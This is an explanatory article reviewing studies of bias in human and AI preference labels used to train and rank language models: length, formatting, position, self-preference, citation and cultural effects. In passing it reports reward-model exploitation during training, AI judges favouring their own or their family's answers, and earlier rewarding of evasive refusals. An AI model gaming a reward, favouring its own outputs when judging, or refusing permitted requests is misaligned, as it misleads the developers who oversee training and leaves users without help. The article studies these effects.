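# Biases of human and AI preference labellers: length, sycophancy and culture

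## Preference labels and what counts as a bias in them

A preference label is a judgment that one of two or more answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect hundreds of thousands of these labels to train models towards the answers that labellers prefer and to rank finished models. The labeller may be a person, usually a paid annotator, or another language model prompted to act as a judge. Both can favour features that have little to do with how good an answer is, and a model trained on their labels can pick up the same preferences.

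### From a choice to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many models. Someone asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check recent sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, which was more up to date but also much longer and more cautious. The label records only that preference, not which of these differences led to it.

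Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such choices to train a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for an existing model, GPT-3, to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise labels.

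OpenAI next trained a reward model on these labels. A reward model is a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, a score for an answer to a given prompt. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

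If the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ are equal, the chance that a labeller prefers A is 50%. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. Liu and colleagues point out that only differences between scores matter, since adding ten points to every answer's score would leave the probabilities unchanged.

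In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is imperfect and unrestricted training would exploit its errors. Training for higher scores can also amplify a small bias in the labels. InstructGPT's developers needed no new human labels for this step. Some later methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, train directly on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model, so the labels matter just as much.

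### Putting a model in the annotator's place

Replacing human labels with AI labels changes one step of this procedure. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) made this change at the AI company Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*, which introduced the name RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They showed a language model a conversation, two candidate replies marked A and B, and a written principle, such as choosing the less harmful reply. The prompt ended with "The answer is:", and the researchers used the probabilities the model then gave to A and B as the label. They wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. They mixed the resulting 182,831 harmlessness labels with 135,296 human labels on helpfulness, then trained a reward model in the usual way.

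Bai and colleagues wanted supervision that could keep up with more capable models, and a short, readable list of training goals that they could change without paying for a new round of labels. Lower cost has since become the more obvious attraction of AI labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put an AI label at $0.06 and a human one at $0.67. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives 2026 figures of under a cent for an AI label and a dollar or more for a human one.

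*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared how good a model developers get by spending the same amount on human or synthetic preference data. It priced a human label at $1.30 and a synthetic pair, including writing the conversation, at one to two cents. At every budget where it tried both, up to $1,000, the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data. On helpfulness, human data overtook it for two of three models, but only at $13,000. However, an AI judge did the scoring, so the results depend on that judge's own preferences, which two of the researchers checked by labelling only 50 comparisons per task.

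### Noise shrinks and bias stays

Preference labels contain two kinds of error, and collecting more labels reduces only one of them, noise. Suppose one of two answers is better, and each annotator independently picks it 70% of the time. The majority of five annotators is then right about 84% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 98%. The 70% figure is not wildly pessimistic. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, as they would if each were right about 84% of the time and their errors were independent. Banerjee and colleagues cite 63% agreement for an earlier Anthropic dataset, which would correspond to about 75% accuracy under the same assumptions.

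An AI judge that picks the longer of two equally good answers 65% of the time is biased, and collecting more labels will not change that rate. A million labels would only allow a more precise estimate of it, to within about a tenth of a percentage point. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to such labels will score the longer answer 0.62 points higher for its length alone. Majority voting makes the bias worse. If the judge labels each pair five times, with independent draws, and the developer keeps the majority verdict, the longer answer wins about 76% of the time.

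The sums for the five annotators rest on independence, and real labellers share some of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the right answer. If $k$ labellers have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

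$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine were wrong together, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli's corresponding estimate for human annotators was 5.8, though people had something of a home advantage, since other people had set the standard.

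Better judges may still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that three leading models from different companies were 91–93% accurate on a set of preference pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with about 0.2 for a group of weaker open models. Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that repeated votes by small Qwen3 models had a correlation above 0.94. An error that every labeller shares acts like a bias on that item, whatever its cause, because voting among those labellers will not expose it.

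Bias from the order of the answers is easy to remove. In the same experiments, a stronger judge, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the two answers. If a developer randomises the order, a preference for the first answer becomes noise, which averaging then removes. Length bias can't be removed this way, because length is a property of the answer itself.

### Biased compared with what?

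A biased label departs from some standard, and there are at least three possible standards.

The most natural standard for measuring bias in a preference label is the true quality of the answer. This standard works well where a fact settles the matter, such as whether code runs or who is the president of South Africa. It works less well for a poem or for advice about a divorce.

Researchers more often use the majority preference of some annotator pool as the standard, because they can measure it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) takes this approach formally, defining bias as any gap between the probability that an AI judge prefers an answer and the probability that a human evaluator does. Under this definition, human labels as a whole cannot be biased, and errors that humans share with the AI judge do not count as bias. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from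 Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF experiment, calls it "perilous" to grade a model with the same group of people whose labels trained it, since good marks show only that the model has learned to satisfy that group.

The remaining candidate is the values of the people who will use the model. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators were not a representative sample of those users. The annotators were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they followed OpenAI's instructions and worked on prompts from its customers. If annotators from different places systematically prefer different answers, a judge that perfectly reproduces the majority preferences of one pool may still be biased for users elsewhere.

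Whether a preference label counts as biased depends on the standard used to judge it, as a case from Anthropic shows. In earlier work, the company had asked crowd workers to compare replies to dangerous or offensive prompts by how harmful they were. The workers tended to reward evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". This was correct under their instructions, because an evasive reply does no harm, but it was a bias by the standard of a user who wanted to know what was wrong with the request. Bai and colleagues list getting rid of evasive replies among their reasons for trying AI labels. They also told human evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Much of the bias therefore probably came from the original instructions, and rather little from the workers.

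Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers seldom say what role their annotators have. Annotators may extend the developer's own judgment to cases it has no time to decide. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have their own authority as representatives of the public. Each role sets a different reference for judging the labels. A developer that only wants its own judgment extended can overrule any label it dislikes, but overruling a representative panel defeats the purpose of having one. Coyne classifies InstructGPT's annotators as extending the developer's judgment, partly because OpenAI screened applicants by how often they agreed with its researchers. Because of that screening, the annotators' majority view is not an independent sample of opinion.

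*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreement in two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair. Annotators preferred opposite answers in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In samples of these disagreements checked by hand, differing tastes in length played a part in 38% and 44% of cases, and an outright error in an answer in only 14% and 24%. Many of the rest came from prompts that allowed two reasonable readings. Such pairs may have no single right answer for averaged labels to recover.

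The Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish annotators who disagree from annotators who are nearly indifferent. If six people in ten firmly want the short answer and four firmly want the long one, the fitted gap between the answers' scores is 0.41 points. The gap would be the same if all ten were nearly indifferent and chose the short answer 60% of the time. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained gave about as large a score gap on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed.

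### Agreement beyond chance

Studies that compare labellers usually report how often they agree, and the raw percentage can mislead. Two people flipping coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each labeller picks each option. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. InstructGPT's 73% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.45 if either answer in a pair was equally likely to win.

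Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a ranking. In the study by Banerjee and colleagues, two human annotators agreed on 80% of helpfulness comparisons, for a kappa of 0.58. Two AI judges agreed on 84%, but their kappa was only 0.44, which implies that chance alone would have given them about 71% agreement. Chance agreement is this high when one side wins most of the comparisons, because two judges who both usually vote for that side will often match by chance.

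Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend kappa and related measures over raw percentages. But they also retell a story in which researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked hard to make their coders agree on how violent television programmes were. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kappa doesn't measure whether labels are correct, so two judges that both favour long answers will have a high kappa with each other. Coyne argues that a low kappa is not a sign of failure when annotators are there to represent a divided public.

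### "High-noise, low-bias"

A common rule of thumb, from Lambert's textbook, is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data is "low-noise and high-bias". On this view, human labels are inconsistent but reliable once cleaned, while AI labels are consistent but have biases that run through the whole dataset and affect the trained model in unintended ways.

Some evidence supports the part about noise. The judge that labelled the synthetic data for Banerjee and colleagues voted 32 times on each pair, with the order shuffled. On helpfulness, 91.9% of its votes matched its own majority. But it is much easier for a judge to agree with itself than for two people to agree with each other, and the researchers warn that such consistency does not show that a judge reflects human preferences.

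The part about bias is harder to assess because Lambert's rule doesn't specify what bias is measured against. Human labels have low bias more or less by definition if the reference is the majority of the same annotator pool. But the claim could easily be false if the reference is true quality or the values of users, and the crowd workers who rewarded evasive replies are one example against it. A fair test would have people and AI judges label the same answers, with the reference stated in advance.

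## Experts, crowd workers and an AI judge labelling the same answers

MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers written by six language models. Many of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. Two crowd workers, two screened experts and GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, labelled each pair. Miranda and colleagues built the dataset to study which comparisons a developer should send to people and which to an AI judge. It has no answer key, so researchers can use it to see how the three kinds of labeller differ, but not which of them is right.

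### Which traits go with winning

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured what each labeller tends to reward. They took about 10,000 MultiPref pairs and a list of 40 traits, such as being more verbose, more polite or more factually correct. For each pair and each trait, an AI annotator (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) picked the answer that showed the trait more, or declared that the trait did not separate the two. The researchers then compared these picks with the preference labels, using a metric they call strength:

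$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait than the other. Kappa measures agreement between which answer has more of the trait and which answer won the comparison. The trait annotator saw the answers in random order, so chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is twice the agreement rate, minus one. Strength ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 if the answers in every pair differ in the trait and the one with more of it always wins, and −1 if that one always loses.

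The formula includes relevance to keep rare traits from topping the list. Findeis and colleagues also analysed 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. One answer was more offensive than the other in only 70 of them. Visitors usually voted for the more offensive answer, so this trait had the highest kappa of all, 0.74, but its strength was only 0.005.

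For MultiPref, the researchers divided the expert labels into two sets, each covering every pair once, and did the same with the crowd labels. The five traits on which the labellers differed most were these:

| The preferred answer... | Experts, set 1 | Experts, set 2 | Crowd, set 1 | Crowd, set 2 | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
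| uses more formal language | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| is more concise | −0.26 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

All the labellers lean the same way. Allowing for ties, experts lean least on every trait, crowd workers lean more, and the AI judge leans most. The two sets of labels from the same pool never differ by more than 0.02, so this order is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

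The differences are small, though. One answer was more verbose than the other in 96% of pairs, so a strength of 0.30 means experts chose the more verbose answer about 66% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo's 0.38 corresponds to about 70%. People and the AI judge share most of the preference for verbose answers in MultiPref.

Findeis and colleagues suggest that AI judges may follow simpler heuristics than people do, and that crowd workers may follow simpler ones than experts. Length and tidiness will predict a labeller's choices well if the labeller mostly checks for them, but less well if the labeller works through the content.

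Random error might explain the gap between experts and crowd workers. Suppose the experts had the same preferences as the crowd but flipped their choice at random on another 7% or 8% of pairs. Each of their measured preferences would then be about 15% weaker than the crowd's. The actual shortfall is between 12% and 16% on four of the five traits. Random error is a weaker explanation for GPT-4-Turbo's figures, which exceed the crowd's by only 2% or 3% for verbosity and concision, but by about a quarter for bold and italics and a third for formal language. The AI judge therefore seems to have a particular preference for formal, formatted text, as well as being more consistent.

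Strength is a correlation, so it can't show why a labeller preferred an answer. A labeller may prefer a longer answer because it is more complete. In the Chatbot Arena sample, the answers that Gemini marked as more factually correct also tended to be more verbose and better structured. Only controlled tests that change nothing but an answer's length can separate a preference for length from a preference for what longer answers contain.

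Another weakness is that an AI model, Gemini, annotated the traits. Two of the researchers checked its annotations by labelling ten traits on 101 comparisons themselves. Where they and Gemini both marked a trait as present, Gemini picked the same answer as they did 95% of the time for verbosity and 89% for structured formatting, but only 64% for factual correctness. Ordinary mistakes should matter little for the table, because all five columns rely on the same annotations. But Gemini and GPT-4-Turbo may rate formality similarly to each other and differently from people, which would inflate the AI judge's figure.

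When GPT-4o-mini replaced the original trait annotator, on 1,000 pairs, the crowd's leanings were still stronger than the experts' on seven of the ten strongest traits. The gap for verbosity was wider than before, at 0.35 against 0.23.

### When experts and the crowd pick different winners

Two pools of labellers can have similar leanings on average and still disagree about many individual pairs. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, counted disagreements on individual pairs in MultiPref and found that the two experts on a pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time, when they could choose either answer or a tie. MultiPref's creators had assumed for simplicity that annotators within one group do not vary.

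Each pool had only two annotators, so any disagreement left it without a majority. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed and the two crowd workers also agreed. Experts and crowd workers gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, and in the remaining disagreements one pool called a tie while the other chose a winner. Jha found a similar rate of opposite winners in MT-Bench, an older set of human judgments, where the benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

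The share of such reversals in the whole dataset depends on how split pools are counted. The 9.2% in Jha's subset is about 265 pairs, or 2.5% of MultiPref. In every pair outside that subset, at least one pool was split. Treating splits as ties leaves the figure at 2.5%, while another rule raises it to 29.8%.

Despite these disagreements, the six models that wrote the answers ranked in the same order under expert and crowd labels, because each model's win rate averages over thousands of pairs and most reversals cancel out. But Jha warns against relying much on this result. Changing the pool of labellers moved individual win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates a 38% chance that they would have swapped places. When Jha resampled the pairs at random, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the resamples.

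Larger rankings have more models within the same range of win rates. If the effect of changing pools stays the same size, Jha calculates an 86% chance that at least one model changes position in a ranking of ten, and near certainty in a ranking of twenty. This extrapolation assumes that the shifts are independent and roughly normal, which is hard to test with only six models. Larger rankings are probably still more likely to change, since public leaderboards often have dozens of models with small gaps between them.

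Jha also asked three open-weight AI judges, two Qwen models and Google's Gemma 4, to label 2,500 MultiPref pairs. All three agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', so a judge's reported agreement with humans depends partly on which humans did the labelling. The larger Qwen model agreed with the crowd on 53.8% of pairs and with the experts on 46.9%, a difference of 6.9 points. The difference was 5.2 points for the smaller Qwen model and 3.7 points for Gemma.

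These numbers cover only the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. The evidence for a lean towards the crowd is weaker in the whole sample, which Jha had chosen in advance for the main analysis. There, the differences were between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three confidence intervals reached zero.

Jha first explained the lean as a result of noise in the labels, which weakens any measured agreement. On that account, a more consistent judge should show a larger lean, because less of its own noise blurs the comparison. Instead, the least consistent judge had the largest lean and the most consistent had the smallest, so Jha withdrew the explanation. With only three judges, two of them almost equally consistent, this is weak evidence either way. Jha's remaining suggestion is that developers train such models mostly on crowd workers' preferences, which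 would make the judges' preferences resemble the crowd's from the start. Checking this would require knowing what data the three models were trained on.

Other factors may affect the labels more than the choice of pool does. Jha kept the same judge and changed only its output format, from a small structured record to a bare number. The judge gave the same label in both formats on 47.2% of 500 items. Of the verdicts that switched from one answer to the other, 146 went from the first answer to the second and three went the other way.

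### Reversed verdicts and a net lean

When Jha swapped the order of the two answers, the three AI judges reversed their verdicts on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of items. Yet Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, calls position bias negligible. Five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, had position bias scores of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The two studies measured different quantities. Jha reports a reversal rate, which is how often a judge changes its choice when the two answers are swapped. Soumik reports a net lean, which is the share of verdicts for the answer shown first minus the share for the answer shown second. A judge that can't tell two answers apart and picks at random reverses itself on half of all pairs, but its net lean is zero because it picks the first and second answers equally often. A judge that always picks the first answer reverses itself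 on every pair and has a net lean of 1.

They also used different material. Soumik measured position bias on 50 pairs of identical answers, and the judge could call a tie. Identical texts are easy to recognise as equally good, so a judge may handle such pairs perfectly and still be swayed by order when it compares different answers of similar quality. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, an earlier paper with the same main title, collected over 150,000 evaluations from 15 judges and found that position bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between the answers.

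Soumik found that five judges with almost no net lean on identical answers still changed some verdicts on real comparisons when the order of the answers was swapped. Soumik ran each judge on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. The share of ties rose by between 8 and 17 percentage points, so at least that share of verdicts changed with the order. Soumik calls this instability position sensitivity, to distinguish it from position bias.

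A high enough reversal rate does prove that order has a systematic effect. If a judge has a stable preference and picks its favourite with probability $p$ each time, independently, its two verdicts will differ with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

Inconsistency alone never produces a reversal rate above 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used this limit to test judges from four open-weight model families in *Who Judges Matters*. Google's Gemma 2 exceeded it, reversing itself on 78.8% of pairs. Across the four families, the judges picked the first answer 77.8% of the time, a net lean of more than 0.5. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Jha's three reversal rates are all below 50%, so they could come from inconsistency, a moderate lean, or both.

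Having a judge compare the answers in both orders, the usual remedy for position bias, can lower accuracy. On LLMBar, a set of test pairs in which one answer is clearly better, Soumik's rule of declaring a tie when the two verdicts disagree lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62%, because it turned some correct verdicts into ties.

### Preference for a judge's own family

AI judges also tend to favour answers from their own model family, meaning the related models that one developer releases under a common name, such as GPT, Claude or Qwen. Measuring how much more often a judge picks its own family's answers than other families' answers does not separate favouritism from quality, since a strong family's answers should often win.

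Awuni and colleagues show that the obvious measure of self-preference can be badly misleading. It made their Qwen judge look heavily biased and their Yi judge hardly biased at all, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four families and Yi's the worst. The researchers therefore compared the judges on the same answers, checking, for example, whether the Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers more than the other three judges did. On this measure, all four judges favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 percentage points for Llama, 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma.

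No judge in this experiment rated its own answers, so the result applies only to answers from other models in the judge's family. Awuni and colleagues also had people label some of the pairs, and adding these labels to their statistical model as a measure of quality did not weaken the family effect. This check is limited because the two annotators they kept agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 medical questions that practising US physicians had submitted online, then ranked all eight answers to each question with authorship hidden. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave that answer.

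All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and had little to do with how good a model's answers were. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of its competitors', but the other judges also ranked them first overall, and its bias was 0.97 places, below the average. The two Qwen models' answers came last, and both models also ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did.

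When Ansari and colleagues counted both models in a family as "own", judges favoured their "own" answers by an average of 1.27 places. That figure includes each judge's own answers, so it does not show separately how much judges favour their relatives. The study also has no human reference, because physicians have not finished their review. The results show that judges rank their own answers higher than other judges do, but in principle a judge could be right about its own answers and the others wrong.

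Hiding the authors' names does little to reduce the bias. The judges in Ansari and colleagues' main experiment did not know the names, and revealing them for 200 questions reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. The judges seem to respond to something in the text itself, possibly its familiarity. Awuni and colleagues found that a judge's model assigns about twice as high a probability per token (a word or piece of a word) to text from its own family as to other text. When they accounted for this, the statistical effect of family shrank by 61%. They do not treat this as proof that familiarity causes the bias, because a shared idea of good writing could make a text both more predictable and more highly rated.

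*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes an experiment that removed writing style as a factor. Ten models rated sets of story requirements that models had selected from a shared list, so none of the wording was their own. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, which fits the idea that style drives it in blind comparisons. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. This label effect is harder to reconcile with the small effect of names in the medical study. Models may recognise their own work less readily from a product name than from the word "self", which could explain the difference.

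The practical risk for preference labels is that a judge used to train another model from the same family will tend to reward the habits the two already share.

### How people and AI judges weigh citations

Citations matter more as people use AI to search the scientific literature, but MultiPref's general chatbot answers are poorly suited to studying them. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, in which 102 researchers chose between two cited answers to a scientific question. The team then gave the same pairs to four open-weight AI judges and estimated how much each feature of an answer changed its chance of winning. The effects below are for a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature, with length and content held constant.

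People preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources, but with fewer citations overall. More diverse citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, and a higher count lowered it by 3.5. The AI judges favoured diversity more strongly, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, but they differed on the number of citations. Skywork, a model trained specifically as a judge, penalised a high count by 12.8 points, while Gemma and Qwen showed no clear preference.

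A second dataset, ResearchQA, has only 169 usable comparisons, labelled by annotators who had doctorates or were working towards them. These annotators penalised answers by 10.1 points when the citations did not match the reference list. The AI judges showed no comparable penalty. In both datasets, people could open the cited sources but the AI judges could not, which may explain some of the difference.

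In a separate experiment, scrambling the words in the references' titles or changing their publication years did make the judges less likely to pick an answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. But wrong years in the past had a larger effect than years in the future, which are obviously impossible, so it is unclear whether the judges were assessing the references' validity or reacting to how they looked.

The study also found that the order seen in MultiPref does not hold in every dataset. In SciArena, people had no clear preference for longer answers, while Gemma and Qwen had a strong one. In ResearchQA, people favoured longer answers by 21.4 points, about twice as much as the AI judge with the strongest preference for length. These are correlations from particular groups of annotators, but they suggest that whether AI judges exaggerate human leanings depends on who the people are and what they are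 judging.

### Same features, different weights

AI judges also differ from one another, and Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *JudgeProfile*. Two judges may disagree because they assess an answer's attributes differently, or because they give those attributes different weight. The researchers had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail.

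Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two plans for exercising at home. All 19 found one plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the other more insightful. In a small study of 23 selected cases, seven human raters similarly agreed on 92.3% of attribute comparisons but on only 62.1% of winners.

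The 85.9% figure somewhat overstates how alike the judges are. It leaves out two judges with severe position bias and every attribute verdict that changed with the order of the answers. Agreement was also much lower on some of the attributes that mattered most. Judges who picked different winners agreed only 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy and 66.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, so some of their disagreements were about the facts.

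Many other disagreements are about priorities. Cao and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts each judge's overall choice by weighting its verdicts on individual attributes. Each judge's weights were stable when the researchers refitted the model on different halves of the data, but they varied a good deal between judges. Gemma 4 gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and the older Gemma 3 gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The experts, crowd workers and GPT-4-Turbo in MultiPref may likewise detect much the same features but weigh them differently.

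Cao and colleagues reweighted each judge's attribute verdicts without retraining the judge, learning the new weights from labels in the dataset they wanted to match. Average agreement with the dataset's labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. In tests on three datasets, most of the gain came from the first 128 to 256 labels. The method brings a judge closer to whoever supplied the labels, but the datasets disagree with each other. More verbose answers tended to win in one and lose in another.

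## Cultural and personal differences among human annotators

People with different backgrounds may want different answers, and Community Alignment is a public dataset for studying those differences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Meta hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At each turn of a conversation, an annotator chose the best of four answers. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same answers. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

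Two older datasets for comparison are HH-RLHF and PRISM. HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, contains crowd workers' judgments of how helpful or harmless a reply is. PRISM has participants from 75 countries, but *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) notes that over 40% were from the United States or the United Kingdom and over 65% were white.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
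|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median conversations per annotator | unknown | 6 | 26 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

### Answers too similar to disagree about

Recruiting annotators from more countries helps little if the answers they choose between are all alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, the labels can't show who would have preferred a religious one.

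Developers usually produce candidate answers by running one or more models several times, independently and with some randomness. To see how varied such answers are, Zhang and colleagues gave everyday prompts to 21 models. They scored the answers on two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance.

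In English, almost all the models' average scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression sides. Only 15% of sets of four answers contained even one traditional answer, and 30% contained one that expressed survival values. If each answer independently has a probability $p$ of being traditional, the chance of getting at least one in a set of four is

$$1-(1-p)^4$$

This is 15% when $p$ is about 4%. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably help, probably because a model can vary its wording a lot without changing the values it expresses.

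Zhang and colleagues' solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They asked one model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose to 53%, although the prompt mentioned neither. In Community Alignment, this method produced three of the four answers in the first turn of each conversation, and the fourth was the ordinary answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 model.

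The researchers then tested whether the more varied answers made preferences easier to learn. They paired prompts from PRISM with three sets of candidate answers: one from repeated runs of Llama 3.3, PRISM's original set from 21 models, and one from Llama 3.3 with negatively correlated sampling. A judge based on GPT-4o labelled each set as though it consistently preferred one of the four values, and the researchers trained two Llama models on the results.

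With either ordinary set, the trained models expressed the chosen value more strongly than the untrained ones only about half the time, which is close to chance. With negatively correlated answers, they did so about 70–90% of the time. Prompting one model for varied answers was therefore more useful than sampling 21 models independently. But GPT-4o both supplied the labels and graded the results, so the gain may be smaller with real annotators, whose choices are less consistent.

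### Small differences between countries, larger ones within them

Zhang and colleagues separately surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. For most prompts, these were two answers from opposite ends of a value dimension, a balanced answer and Llama's default answer.

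The two dimensions did not explain differences between countries, which is surprising because they explain a good deal of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey. The researchers suggest that the prompts were too mundane. The survey includes questions about God, abortion and national pride, while the prompts were requests for things like travel tips and help with writing.

Americans chose Llama's default answer 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Random choice would give 25%. The default may suit Americans best, but all the answers were originally in English and most participants outside the United States read translations, so language may also have affected the choices.

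Within each country, people's scores were spread over all four combinations of values. Zhang and colleagues conclude that preferences vary widely, and they calculate that the models' English answers match only 41% of people's scores. But each score rests on very few choices, about three per dimension for the average American. About 14 of a person's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, or roughly seven each if evenly divided, and the main analysis excluded every choice of the default answer. If people picked at random among the three remaining answers, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the apparent variety must therefore be chance, and the 41% figure is less certain than one would expect from a survey this large.

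### Finding out what each group rewards

Annotators who have each labelled many comparisons provide better evidence of personal differences. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied such annotators in Community Alignment and compared the dataset with six others. Findeis and colleagues had started from a list of 40 traits, but Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find the relevant traits without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that describes each example with a few features from a longer list.

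The method converts each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. The sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct this difference from 32 features, of which only about four are active for each pair. This limit pushes each feature to capture a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as one answer using a list where the other uses paragraphs.

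A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words. Another model checks the description against 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't match. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

On average across the datasets, these features achieved about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over random guessing. The measured effects are correlations.

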